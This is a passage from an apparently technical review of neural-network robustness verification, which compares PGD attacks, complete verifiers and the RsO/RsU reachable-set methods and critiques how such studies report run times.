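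Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, define the bounds this way and add a third number, an upper bound from the verifier itself. A complete verifier also finds counterexamples, and each image with a counterexample lowers this upper bound on robust accuracy. The gap between the verifier's upper and lower bounds is the share of images on which it ran out of time.

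### How many counterexamples PGD misses

If a verifier reaches a definite answer for every image, we can measure the full difference between U and R. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture. Each was trained separately for one value of ε, so the rows below differ in the network as well as in ε.

| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD broke |
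|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without a perturbation, because these need no attack. At ε = 0.1, PGD looks like a good substitute for the verifier. At ε = 0.4, it misses 976 of the 10,000 test images, or 43 per cent of the correctly classified images that have a counterexample. The verifier found a counterexample for every image that PGD broke, and took about ten hours on eight processor cores to check a full test set.

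Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by distance to the nearest counterexample and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each group from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but much less often when it approached ε. Their explanation is that a nearby counterexample usually comes with many others, which together have a large basin of attraction, while a nearest counterexample almost at the limit leaves little room for others.

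The example network doesn't follow this pattern, which is an observation about trained networks and not a law about PGD. The nearest counterexample is at distance 0.75 when c = 1.5 and at 0.995 when c = 1.99, but PGD fails from the same quarter of the square in both cases. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network so that as many counterexamples as possible lie just inside the limit. The network would then look robust under PGD even though it wasn't. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is designed to hide counterexamples from PGD.

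Xiao and colleagues' results illustrate the three bounds when some images remain undecided. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether training penalized undecided ReLUs, a penalty that makes verification faster. They ran a 40-step PGD attack and gave the verifier 120 seconds per image. The figures below cover the full 10,000-image test sets.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Verifier's upper bound | Proved robust |
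|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3, no penalty | 91.64% | 83.83% | 77.99% |
| Digits, ε = 0.3, with penalty | 92.05% | 81.70% | 80.68% |
| Colour images, ε = 8/255, no penalty | 31.28% | 33.46% | 7.09% |

For the first network, PGD accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 13.65 percentage points. Images for which the verifier found counterexamples that PGD missed account for 7.81 of those points. The verifier timed out on the images that make up the other 5.84 points, so they may or may not be robust. The true share of robust images is below 84 per cent, although PGD accuracy is above 90 per cent.

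The second network also has slightly higher accuracy than the first under PGD. But the verifier's bounds put the first network's robust accuracy between 77.99 and 83.83 per cent and the second's between 80.68 and 81.70 per cent, so either could be more robust.

On the third network, by contrast, PGD broke more images than the verifier did, so PGD gives the better upper bound. But the verifier left undecided almost all of the images in the 24-point gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy. The low certified accuracy could mean that the network is fragile or that 120 seconds was too short. The penalty raised certified accuracy on this task from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification.

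Other rows in their results need more care because the sample sizes differ. They verified their larger networks on only the first 1,000 images, and a network with plain adversarial training on only 100. For that last network, they report a verifier upper bound of 96 per cent, based on the 100 images, and a PGD accuracy of 95.04 per cent, which must come from a larger sample. The verifier appears to have found fewer counterexamples than PGD, but the difference of about one point is a single image in the smaller sample.

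*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) covers networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output 0 or 1. A solver for logical formulas can handle such networks quickly, and the one in the paper finished every image without a timeout, leaving none undecided. On a small digit classifier with ε = 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 80.70 per cent and exact robust accuracy was 66.42 per cent, so PGD missed existing attacks on 14.28 per cent of images. Verification took an average of 0.015 seconds per image, so a complete verifier isn't necessarily slow.

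These networks are difficult for PGD because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero gradient almost everywhere, like the left triangle in the example. The attack has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute, and its strength depends heavily on which substitute is used. Jia and Rinard trained and attacked one classifier of colour images with a simple substitute, and another with a substitute tuned for stronger attacks. PGD accuracy was similar for the two networks, at 22.79 and 24.69 per cent. Their exact robust accuracies were further apart, at 11.13 and 20.08 per cent, because the first network had mostly learned to resist a weak attack.

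### Certified and timed-out images in 2026

Verifiers have improved since these studies, but on some networks they still leave a wide range of possible values for robust accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, contributed to the 2026 competition, uses six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. To select its problems, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracies and timeouts. True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the percentage of images that timed out.

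| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
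| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small colour images. For the first network, the verifier proved 66.04 per cent of the images robust and timed out on 6.58 per cent. Robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04 per cent, if every timed-out image has a counterexample, and 72.62 per cent, if every one is robust. The network misclassifies 16.46 per cent of the images without any perturbation, and the other 10.92 per cent have counterexamples.

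The wide network's range contains the standard network's entire range, so the wide network could be anywhere from almost nine points more robust to twelve points less robust. Its certified accuracy is nearly six points lower, but that alone doesn't show that widening the network made it less robust. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so none of the three comparisons has a definite winner.

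Closing the gaps would take a lot of computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 images reached the time limit without a verdict, after almost 35 days of running time in total. A stronger attack could narrow the ranges only by lowering their upper ends.

### How long a failed attack takes

A verifier stops when it has a proof or a counterexample, whereas PGD stops early only if it finds a counterexample. A robust input has none, so PGD runs until it reaches a limit set by the user.

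In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a radio system in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers, a second reconstructs it at the receiver, and a third classifies the result. They asked whether blur, channel noise and deliberate interference could change the classification. They ran PGD and two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on 600 such questions with a time limit of 60 seconds. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines a search method from logic solvers with bounds on the network.

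PGD found counterexamples for 291 questions, taking close to 0 seconds on each. On the other 309, it ran for the full 60 seconds without finding one. Its median time was therefore about 60 seconds, compared with about 10 for α,β-CROWN and 12 for NeuralSAT. The verifiers proved robustness for 263 of those 309 questions, leaving 46 with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

PGD's median run time depends almost entirely on how many of the questions have counterexamples that it can find. It succeeded on slightly less than half, so its median is the 60-second time limit, which makes it appear five or six times slower than the verifiers. Ten more successes would have brought the median down to nearly 0, with the same algorithm on the same hardware. A ten-minute limit would have raised it to ten minutes, and with a cap of a few dozen steps PGD might have finished almost immediately on every question.

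The verifiers' run times on vulnerable cases include time spent running an attack. Le and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both first use an attack to search for a counterexample, and try to prove robustness only if the attack fails. α,β-CROWN found the same number of vulnerable cases as PGD.

A second experiment in the same work shows that a failed attack reveals little. Le and colleagues varied how many numbers the system transmits and asked 300 questions for each size. PGD failed about as often at the smallest size (194 questions with 16 numbers) as at the largest (209 with 64). NeuralSAT, however, proved 150 cases robust with 16 numbers but only one with 64.

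Le and colleagues conclude that the compact system is more secure, but their evidence shows only that it is easier to verify. NeuralSAT's results imply that between 50 and 65 per cent of cases are robust in the compact system, which uses 16 numbers, and between 0.3 and 69 per cent in the larger one, which uses 64. The larger system might therefore be much less robust than the compact one, or up to 19 percentage points more robust. PGD found more counterexamples in the compact system (106) than in the larger one (91).

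### Comparing attacks with each other

PGD's run time depends on its limits, so comparisons between attacks need a common limit, but researchers choose very different ones. Xiao and colleagues used 40 steps. A 2026 competition benchmark for vision transformers used up to 100,000 steps per image (1,000 restarts of 100 steps) to filter out images that PGD could break.

Some attacks do more work per step than others, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of forward and backward passes instead of the number of steps. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes, including those used for restarts and internal searches for good settings, and stops the attack when it exceeds the limit. The wrapper also keeps the best counterexample from the whole run, whereas many implementations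 return only the last point they reach.

Under such a budget, more restarts leave fewer steps for each run. In the example network with c = 1.5 and α = 0.25, a single run of 20 steps misses with probability 25 per cent. Two runs of ten steps use the same total number of steps, but the probability that both miss is 6.25 per cent, because ten steps are enough from any start outside the left triangle.

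Splitting the budget across several random starts can also lower an attack's score. Cinà and colleagues tested several implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. One software library runs it with five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. For attacks such as APGD that work at a fixed ε, AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. The five starts used so many passes at each ε that the search ended before it reached the smaller values. In one CIFAR-10 test, the original code scored about 91 per cent and the library's version scored 26 per cent.

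This score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, covers many values of ε at once. For each attack they plot accuracy under attack against ε and measure the area under the curve. A better attack has a smaller area. They then build a reference attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. If ρ is the accuracy without attack and ε₀ is the point at which the reference attack breaks every image, the score of an attack with area A is

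(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_ref),

where A_ref is the area for the reference attack. For instance, if ρ = 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and A_ref = 0.04, an attack with area 0.05 scores 0.05/0.06, or 83 per cent. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and none reached 100 per cent.

Counting passes removes much of the arbitrariness in run times, but attacks with similar counts can still take very different amounts of time. On CIFAR-10, one implementation of PGD used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes and took 282 seconds. BIM, a closely related attack, used 999 forward and 989 backward passes in a different library and took 692 seconds. Because the counts are almost the same, the difference in time comes mainly from the software around the gradient computations.

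A budget of passes through the network doesn't carry over to verifiers. A mixed-integer solver's run time goes to solving linear programs, and a branch-and-bound verifier's goes to computing bounds for parts of the problem. There is no obvious way to convert either into a number of gradient steps. The optimality score's reference consists only of attacks, so a counterexample that all 102 implementations miss doesn't affect the score. Finding out whether such counterexamples exist requires a verifier.

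## The 2020 study that called its own run-time comparison biased

Kopetzki and Günnemann posted *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* online in July 2020, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2021. Its two methods, RsO and RsU, compute an outer and an inner approximation of a network's reachable set, respectively. Kopetzki and Günnemann compare them with attacks and verifiers, but they call a run-time comparison "biased" because RsO and RsU return a whole set, while the other tools only verify or attack.

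This is a reasonable point about some of the other methods, but DeepZono also computes an output set. RsO's run time comes mainly from splitting sets into many pieces, which it would have to do even if it returned only a verdict.

### How RsO and RsU work

The perturbation set has to be a zonotope, with centre z, generators (direction vectors) g1, …, gn and coefficients β1, …, βn. A layer's weights W and constants b map this zonotope exactly to another one. The centre becomes Wz + b, each generator gi becomes Wgi, and the coefficients stay the same.

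Both methods then apply ReLU. They compute the range of each coordinate over the zonotope to find which ReLUs are undecided. If r ReLUs are undecided, the zonotope can extend into 2^r quadrants, one for each combination of signs, and both methods treat each quadrant separately. Within a quadrant, ReLU sets the negative coordinates to 0.

The part of a zonotope that lies in one quadrant is usually not a zonotope itself. RsO and RsU therefore approximate it by one, keeping the directions of the generators but shortening them and moving the centre. Kopetzki and Günnemann illustrate this with a zonotope that has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its first coordinate is always positive. Its second is

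1 + 3β2 + 0.5β3,

which ranges from −2.5 to 4.5, so there are two pieces to approximate.

In the upper piece, the second coordinate is at least 0. RsO keeps every value of β2 that occurs anywhere in the piece. Even with β3 = 1, β2 must be at least −0.5 to keep the coordinate from being negative. The range of β2 therefore shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1], which is three quarters as long, so RsO multiplies the second generator by 0.75. A closed formula gives this factor, so RsO needs no optimisation.

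RsU must keep the entire new zonotope inside the piece, so it allows for the worst value of β3 instead of the best. With β3 = −1, the coordinate is nonnegative only if β2 is at least −1/6, which gives a factor of about 0.58. In general, RsU could shorten several generators to make the zonotope fit, so it solves a linear program. For each generator, it chooses a factor αi between 0 and 1 and a shift δi with |δi| ≤ 1 − αi, maximising the sum of the factors. The new centre is z + Σδigi.

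Working through both pieces gives the following ranges.

| Piece | β2, RsO | β2, RsU | Second coordinate, RsO | Second coordinate, RsU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | −0.5 to 1 | −0.17 to 1 | −1 to 4.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| Lower | −1 to −0.17 | −1 to −0.5 | −2.5 to 1 | −2.5 to 0 |

ReLU then flattens the lower piece onto the line where the second coordinate is 0. The first coordinate runs from 1 to 8.67 in RsO's version, which is exact in this case, and from 1 to 8 in RsU's. The methods repeat these steps at each layer, where any piece may split again, and end with a list of zonotopes.

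To get a verdict, Kopetzki and Günnemann compute a robustness score against each rival class b. For one output zonotope, it is

s_b = z_a − z_b − Σ |g_i,a − g_i,b|,

where a is the predicted class and the subscripts pick out the two classes' coordinates. This is the smallest margin over the zonotope, and the score for the list is the lowest over its members. If every rival's score on the RsO set is positive, the network is robust. If some score on the RsU set is negative, it is not.

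### The two methods on the example network

In the two-input network from earlier, s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2 fill a diamond that extends into all four quadrants. RsO checks one generator and one coordinate at a time. In the quadrant where both units are on, these checks don't rule out any value of x1 or x2, so RsO shortens no generators and keeps the whole diamond. Its area is 8, compared with 2 for the true triangle, 4 for the interval square and 7 for the DeepZ zonotope. But h1 + h2 is at most 2 on the diamond, so RsO gives the exact margin bound, c − 2, while the interval square gave only c − 4 and the DeepZ zonotope c − 3.

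RsU's linear program for the same quadrant fixes x1 at 1 and leaves x2 free, which gives the slanted edge of the triangle. The other three quadrants give the left edge, the bottom edge and the corner (0, 0). The inner set is therefore only the outline of the triangle, but it contains the worst output, so its score is also c − 2.

The flat result comes from the objective. Kopetzki and Günnemann want the zonotope with the largest volume, but they maximise the sum of the factors because the volume grows with each factor. Here factors of 0 and 1 give the largest sum, which is 1. Factors of 0.25 and 0.5 would give a rectangle of area 1 inside the triangle, but their sum is only 0.75.

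### Limits on the number of pieces

For a network with five hidden layers of 30 units, Kopetzki and Günnemann put the worst case at 2^150 pieces, or about 1.43 × 10^45. They therefore let the user set two limits, A on the number of pieces that one zonotope may produce at one layer and B on the number for the whole network.

If a zonotope might produce more than A pieces, RsO replaces them with one box, which loses the dependence between units. With A = 3 in the example network, RsO would return the square, and its margin bound would drop from c − 2 to c − 4. With A = 100, seven undecided ReLUs in one layer are enough to cause this replacement, because they might produce 2^7 = 128 pieces. When the total number of zonotopes exceeds B, RsO keeps the B − 1 largest and encloses the rest in a single box.

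RsU can discard pieces because an inner set is allowed to omit outputs. According to the paper's text, it drops the smallest pieces, but in the pseudocode it stops once it has passed the limit A, regardless of the sizes of the remaining pieces. The two versions would have different run times because stopping early means solving fewer linear programs.

On the five-layer network, raising A increased the number of inputs that RsO proved robust. Raising B up to 10,000 also increased that number, but raising it further did not.

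### Small networks and three input shapes

Kopetzki and Günnemann used small classifiers.

| Data | Input features | Classes | Hidden layers | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 3 | 1–5 of 4 units | 30 |
| Wine | 13 | 3 | 1–5 of 6 units | 30 |
| Breast tissue | 9 | 6 | 1–3 of 8 units | 30 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 1–2 of 10 units | 86 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 (from 784) | 10 | 1 of 15 units | 200 |
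| Clothing images | 30 (from 784) | 10 | 1 of 15 or 5 of 30 units | 100 |

For the two image collections, the 2020 study used principal component analysis to replace each image's 784 pixels with 30 weighted sums of pixels. The limit ε applies to these sums, so an ε of 0.1 here isn't the same test as an ε of 0.1 per pixel.

The perturbation sets have three shapes. A cube, the usual choice, lets every feature change by up to ε. A box has the same volume as the cube but a different limit for each feature, which Kopetzki and Günnemann derive from the directions in which the data vary most. In a free-shaped set, all features rise or fall together by up to ε, and each can also move by a much smaller amount δ on its own. They intend the free shape to represent a change in an image's brightness. On the reduced images, though, the shared change shifts all 30 sums equally, which generally doesn't brighten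 every pixel by the same amount.

The competing verifiers were DeepZono (the DeepZ method described earlier), DeepPoly, RefineZono and a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter. DeepPoly propagates linear bounds, and RefineZono sharpens DeepZono's results with linear and mixed-integer programming. The study compared RsU with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. It also included an exact reachable-set method from 2017, using Liu and colleagues' implementation.

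On cubes and boxes, RsO proved about as many inputs robust as DeepZono, DeepPoly and RefineZono. RsU found about as many non-robust inputs as PGD on cubes and slightly more on boxes. On free-shaped sets, RsO and RsU did better than the verifiers and PGD.

The advantage on free shapes may come partly from how the rivals received their inputs, which the paper does not explain. A verifier that accepts only boxes must check the smallest box around the free-shaped set, which is a much harder problem. For example, with two features, ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the features differ by at most 0.2 in a free-shaped set around (0, 0), but by up to 2 in the surrounding box. If another class's score depends on that difference, the network may be robust on the free-shaped set but not on the box.

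DeepZono, DeepPoly and RefineZono are all part of ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*. According to its current documentation, which is newer than the study, only DeepZono and RefineZono accept zonotopes as inputs. So at least DeepPoly may have had to verify a larger set.

The PGD results are also hard to interpret, because neither the preprint nor the journal version gives the number of steps, the number of restarts or the step size. Where RsU found an input to be non-robust and PGD did not, a counterexample exists and PGD failed to find it. But the attack may have been short, and a thousand restarts would have taken little time on networks this small.

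Kopetzki and Günnemann also projected each PGD step onto the input zonotope, but did not describe how they computed the projection. For a free-shaped set, it would be easier to take the gradient steps in the coefficients βi, because projecting then only requires clipping each coefficient to between −1 and 1.

### Three days for four hidden units

The comparison with the exact method used 29 correctly classified flowers and the smallest network, an iris classifier with one hidden layer of four units. The perturbation sets were cubes.

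| ε | RsO: proved robust | RsO: time (ms) | RsU: proved non-robust | RsU: time (ms) | Exact: proved robust | Exact: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.46 | 28 | 14.68 ms |
| 0.005 | 29 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.47 | 28 | 14.56 ms |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.46 | 28 | 14.61 ms |
| 0.02 | 29 | 0.58 | 0 | 2.40 | – | over 3 days |

The exact method proved robustness for one fewer flower because it could not solve an optimisation problem for that flower. At ε = 0.02, it had not finished after more than three days.

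Kopetzki and Günnemann suggest that the method is slow because it describes sets by linear inequalities, and that applying ReLU to such a description takes exponential time. They conclude that the reachable set has to be approximated. But four ReLU units can divide a perturbation set into at most 16 pieces, and Yang and colleagues' face-lattice method, also from 2020, computed exact output sets with hundreds of thousands of pieces. The three days therefore reflect this particular implementation, which included a recent bug fix that made the results correct but the run times longer. The case for approximation is stronger for large networks. Wang and colleagues still describe exact star sets as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional inputs.

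The three rows that the exact method completed are also less informative than they look. RsU solves a linear program for each quadrant when a ReLU is undecided, while RsO uses a formula. The two methods take the same time in these rows, which suggests that no ReLUs were undecided. If so, the network is linear on the whole perturbation set and its exact reachable set is a single zonotope, so neither method has to approximate anything. RsU becomes much slower than RsO only at ε = 0.02, where the exact method provides no result for comparison.

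### Does returning a set explain the run times?

Kopetzki and Günnemann overstate what their methods return when they write that they compute "the full reachable set". One method gives only an outer set and the other only an inner set. Matching a complete verifier would require both sets, and even then some inputs could remain undecided.

The description of the rivals also needs correcting. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepZ carries a zonotope through the network and checks robustness on the resulting zonotope. DeepZono therefore has an outer set in memory before it reaches a verdict. ETH Zurich's tool prints "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" or "Failed", along with the time and any counterexample, but not the set. Leaving out the set is an interface decision, and printing it would take almost no extra time. MathWorks' MATLAB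 function *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, which also uses abstract interpretation, the framework behind DeepZ, does return a lower and an upper bound for each output.

RsO and DeepZono handle an undecided ReLU differently. DeepZono adds one generator, so its zonotope grows slowly, while RsO may double the number of zonotopes. This extra work can improve the verdict as well as the set. In the example network with c = 2.5, RsO proves robustness and DeepZono's bound does not. If RsO takes longer on such a problem, the extra time has produced a proof, and a comparison that reports both run times and the number of proofs would show that.

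DeepZono's slower growth in run time matters on large networks. Singh and colleagues ran it on a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units and proved 97 per cent of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds. The largest classifier in Kopetzki and Günnemann's study has 150 hidden units.

The bias argument is stronger for Wong and Kolter's method, which Kopetzki and Günnemann group with methods that optimise over an outer approximation. Such a method bounds one margin at a time and doesn't need an explicit description of the set. The argument also applies to PGD, which evaluates one input after another. But PGD returns a specific input that changes the class, while RsU, as published, only certifies that such an input exists.

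In a sense, no method adds information, since the network and the perturbation set already determine every output. But RsO makes later questions about those outputs quick to answer. Once it has its list of zonotopes, bounding the margin between any two classes takes one sum per zonotope. This is valuable if someone will ask those questions, but for a user who wants only a verdict, it is reasonable to compare the time each method takes to reach one.

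Kopetzki and Günnemann could have directly measured how much of RsU's run time on non-robust inputs goes into completing the full set. Their algorithm takes all pieces through one layer before starting the next, so none reaches the output early. A version that followed one piece at a time to the output could stop at the first negative score, and they could have compared its run time with the original's on those inputs.

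### Recovering an input from the inner set

RsU can produce counterexamples. This follows from Kopetzki and Günnemann's proof of Theorem 3, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The proof shows that RsU's zonotope lies inside the piece it approximates.

Suppose a point in the shortened zonotope has coefficients β̂i. Substituting the new centre and the shortened generators gives

z + Σ δigi + Σ β̂iαigi = z + Σ (δi + αiβ̂i)gi.

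The same point therefore had the coefficients

βi = δi + αiβ̂i

in the zonotope before shortening. These lie between −1 and 1 because |δi| ≤ 1 − αi. The point also lies in the chosen quadrant, where ReLU only sets certain coordinates to 0 and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Linear layers leave them unchanged too. Applying the formula once per layer, from the last ReLU back to the first, gives the coefficients of an input in the original perturbation set, and the network maps that input exactly to the chosen output.

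A counterexample can be found by tracing the worst point in an output zonotope with a negative score back to an input. The point's coefficient β̂i is −1 where g_i,a is larger than g_i,b, and 1 otherwise. Tracing it back takes one multiplication and one addition per generator and layer, which is negligible next to the linear programs. Because computers round, it would be sensible to check the resulting input by running it through the network.

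In the example with c = 1.5, the slanted edge came from α = (0, 1) and δ = (1, 0). The formula gives x1 = 1 and x2 = β̂2, so the edge corresponds to the whole right-hand side of the input square, where every point is a counterexample. RsU therefore gets a continuous family of counterexamples from one linear program, whereas a successful PGD run usually returns a single counterexample.

The limits A and B don't interfere, because RsU only discards pieces. The same formula works for RsO until RsO replaces pieces with a box. After that, the traced input is only a candidate. RsO's zonotope may extend beyond the quadrant, and the network may give a different output there.

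### What the sets were used for

Kopetzki and Günnemann support their claim about extra information with several applications. Most of them need much less than a set.

| Application | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Robustness against particular classes | a margin bound for each rival class |
| Flagging unreliable predictions | a margin bound |
| Training classifiers for robustness | a margin bound with a gradient |
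| Regression | the range of each output |
| Ranking input features | the range of each output |
| Inspecting an autoencoder | output ranges and sample outputs |

The class-specific checks are useful where some mistakes matter more than others. In the breast-tissue data, distinguishing carcinoma from three benign classes is crucial, but confusing those three with each other matters little. The classifier was robust between carcinoma and every other class, but not among the three benign ones. On the clothing images, it was less robust between pullovers and tops or coats than between pullovers and trousers or sandals.

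*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) tabulates which classes an input can reach within a tolerance. Searching for individual altered inputs can provide this information, and a verifier could also provide it by checking each rival class separately. When the tolerance rose from 110 to 350, the score for reaching wrong classes rose from 0.280 to 0.737 for a convolutional network, but only from 0.006 to 0.016 for a random forest.

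Kopetzki and Günnemann flagged unreliable predictions with a threshold on the robustness score and compared this with a threshold on the softmax probabilities. RsO caught 75.0 per cent of the wrong predictions and softmax caught 71.4 per cent, but softmax had the higher overall accuracy, at 90.7 per cent compared with 89.5. The first two percentages fit a test set with as few as 28 wrong predictions, where the difference would be one prediction.

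The study's robust training method adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the worst score of a correctly classified input is negative. This works because the score has a gradient with respect to the network's weights. Continuing to train an ordinary network with this loss gave better robustness on all three input shapes than mixup, a technique that trains on blends of examples.

Regression is a better reason to look beyond verdicts, because a regression model doesn't predict classes that could change. Kopetzki and Günnemann call such a model robust if no output varies over a wider range than the inputs do, and they penalize any excess during training. The penalty made the output ranges smaller. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but the test error rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on abalone data and from 0.12 to 0.18 on aerofoil data.

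The feature ranking also relies on output ranges. The method perturbs one feature by a large amount and the others by a small amount, then measures the size of the resulting output set. On the wine data, four different features ranked first across the samples. With two established explanation methods, the counts were three and five. No correct ranking was known, so none of the three methods could be tested against one.

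The experiment that makes the most use of the sets tests an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. With ε = 0.001 and at most 1,000 zonotopes, RsO and RsU gave similar ranges for each pixel of the reconstruction, so the true ranges must lie close to both. A baseline that ran the network on a billion corners of the input cube gave ranges about half as wide as RsU's. An attack or a robustness verdict could not replace the sets here, and the difference between the two sets shows how far off either could be. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) also recommends using inner sets to measure the quality of outer sets in control engineering.

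### Later work on inner and exact sets

The study has had little direct influence. The Technical University of Munich's page for Kopetzki and Günnemann's article lists four Scopus citations, and there seems to be no published reply to the remark about bias. Work on similar sets has continued, mostly in control theory, where engineers want to know which states of a system are sure to lead to a target.

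*Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) approximates a set from inside and outside with zonotopes aligned to a template, much as RsO and RsU reuse the original generators. It covers linear systems, which have no ReLUs to split.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a method for systems with a neural network as controller. The method scales an outer box inward until it can certify the result as an inner set. The box has to keep its centre, which the paper lists as one of the method's main limitations. RsU avoids this by moving the centre. In the example network, a zonotope that stayed centred on (0, 0) would have to shrink to a single point to fit into the quadrant where both units are on.

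Another 2026 paper, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoids long lists of pieces by using hybrid zonotopes. These have additional coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, so k of them can encode up to 2^k pieces in one description. The description of an exact set then grows linearly with the number of undecided ReLUs instead of exponentially. But finding the smallest margin over such a set is a mixed-integer problem, like the one Tjeng and colleagues give to a solver. The set may therefore be quick to compute but slow to query, whereas RsO does most of its computation before any query. The run time for computing a hybrid zonotope would include only part of the time needed to get an answer.

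Abstract interpretation is also no longer used only to produce verdicts. In a monograph on the subject, Singh et al. (2025) discuss using its results to guide training and explain networks as well as to verify them. Kopetzki and Günnemann had used RsO for the same purposes, and in 2020 they treated these uses as distinguishing their method from DeepZono and its relatives.

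## Where run-time comparisons go wrong

A method that computes a whole output set does more work than one that only returns a verdict, and Kopetzki and Günnemann called their own comparison biased for that reason. Run times also depend on how well developers have optimized each tool, how tight an answer it is designed to give, which hardware and settings it ran with, and how the comparison treats runs that never finished. Some of these effects are large enough to reverse a ranking even when the tools return the same kind of output.

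### Stopping early

A verifier can stop once it knows the sign of the smallest margin, but an exact set computation has to finish every piece. The 2026 competition seems to measure this difference directly. It includes 186 problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and Ladner and colleagues list each tool's time in seconds on every problem. The competition labels a problem UNSAT if no counterexample exists and SAT if one does.

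| Problem | Answer | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | UNSAT | 2.37 | 0.99 | 98.3 |
| 1 | UNSAT | 1.68 | 1.35 | 19.3 |
| 43 | UNSAT | 2.26 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 48 | SAT | 0.32 | 0.27 | 7.30 |

NNV took 41 times as long as α,β-CROWN on problem 0 and 23 times as long on problem 48. NNV can compute exact output sets, which α,β-CROWN can't, but it probably didn't compute one for any problem in the table. These factors therefore don't show how much longer it takes to compute an exact set.

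On problem 48, NNV only had to find a counterexample, which it looks for before computing any reachable sets. It took between 7.2 and 7.4 seconds on nearly all the SAT problems, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead. Its time on problem 0 is an outlier, since it needed only 19 to 22 seconds for each of the next 14 problems. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA were also slower on problem 0 than on problem 1, while nnenum was faster, which suggests that some tools take extra time on their first run.

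Problem 43 gives better evidence. The competition's SAT and UNSAT answers appear in the same order as those of Yang and colleagues (2020), who tested four properties on each of the 45 networks, so the competition seems to use the same problems in the same order. If so, the exact output set for problem 43 has 544,678 pieces. In 2020, the face-lattice method computed them in 1,023 seconds, while NNV did not finish within five hours. In 2026, NNV solved the problem in 38 seconds, almost certainly with an outer set.

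The table also shows that run time depends heavily on the individual tool. Both nnenum and NNV use star sets, but nnenum was 99 times faster than NNV on problem 0 and slower on problem 43.

The 2020 experiments give a cleaner measurement, since they used one computer and gave each parallel tool eight processors. On the first network, ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region and bounds each part with interval arithmetic, proved property 1 in 0.17 seconds. The face-lattice method took 81.70 seconds to compute all 39,810 pieces of the output set, and NNV took 4,203 seconds to compute the same number of pieces. So run times differed by a factor of 51 even between two tools with the same output. The face-lattice method took 480 times as long as ReluVal, but that gap reflects differences in both output and tool design, and we can't tell from run times alone how much each contributed.

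The ability to stop early doesn't guarantee a short run either. For property 2, 39 of the 45 networks have a counterexample, and ReluVal found most of these in under a tenth of a second each. But it took 13,524 seconds to find one on another network, and 6,166 and 7,842 seconds to prove that two others have none. These three runs make up 98 per cent of its total time on the property.

### Asking several questions of one set

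An exact output set can answer later questions too, so its cost can be spread over several of them. Let S be the time to compute the set, L the time to check one property against it, and V the time a verifier needs for one verdict. For n properties, the set costs S + nL in total and the verifier costs nV. The set is cheaper when

n > S / (V − L),

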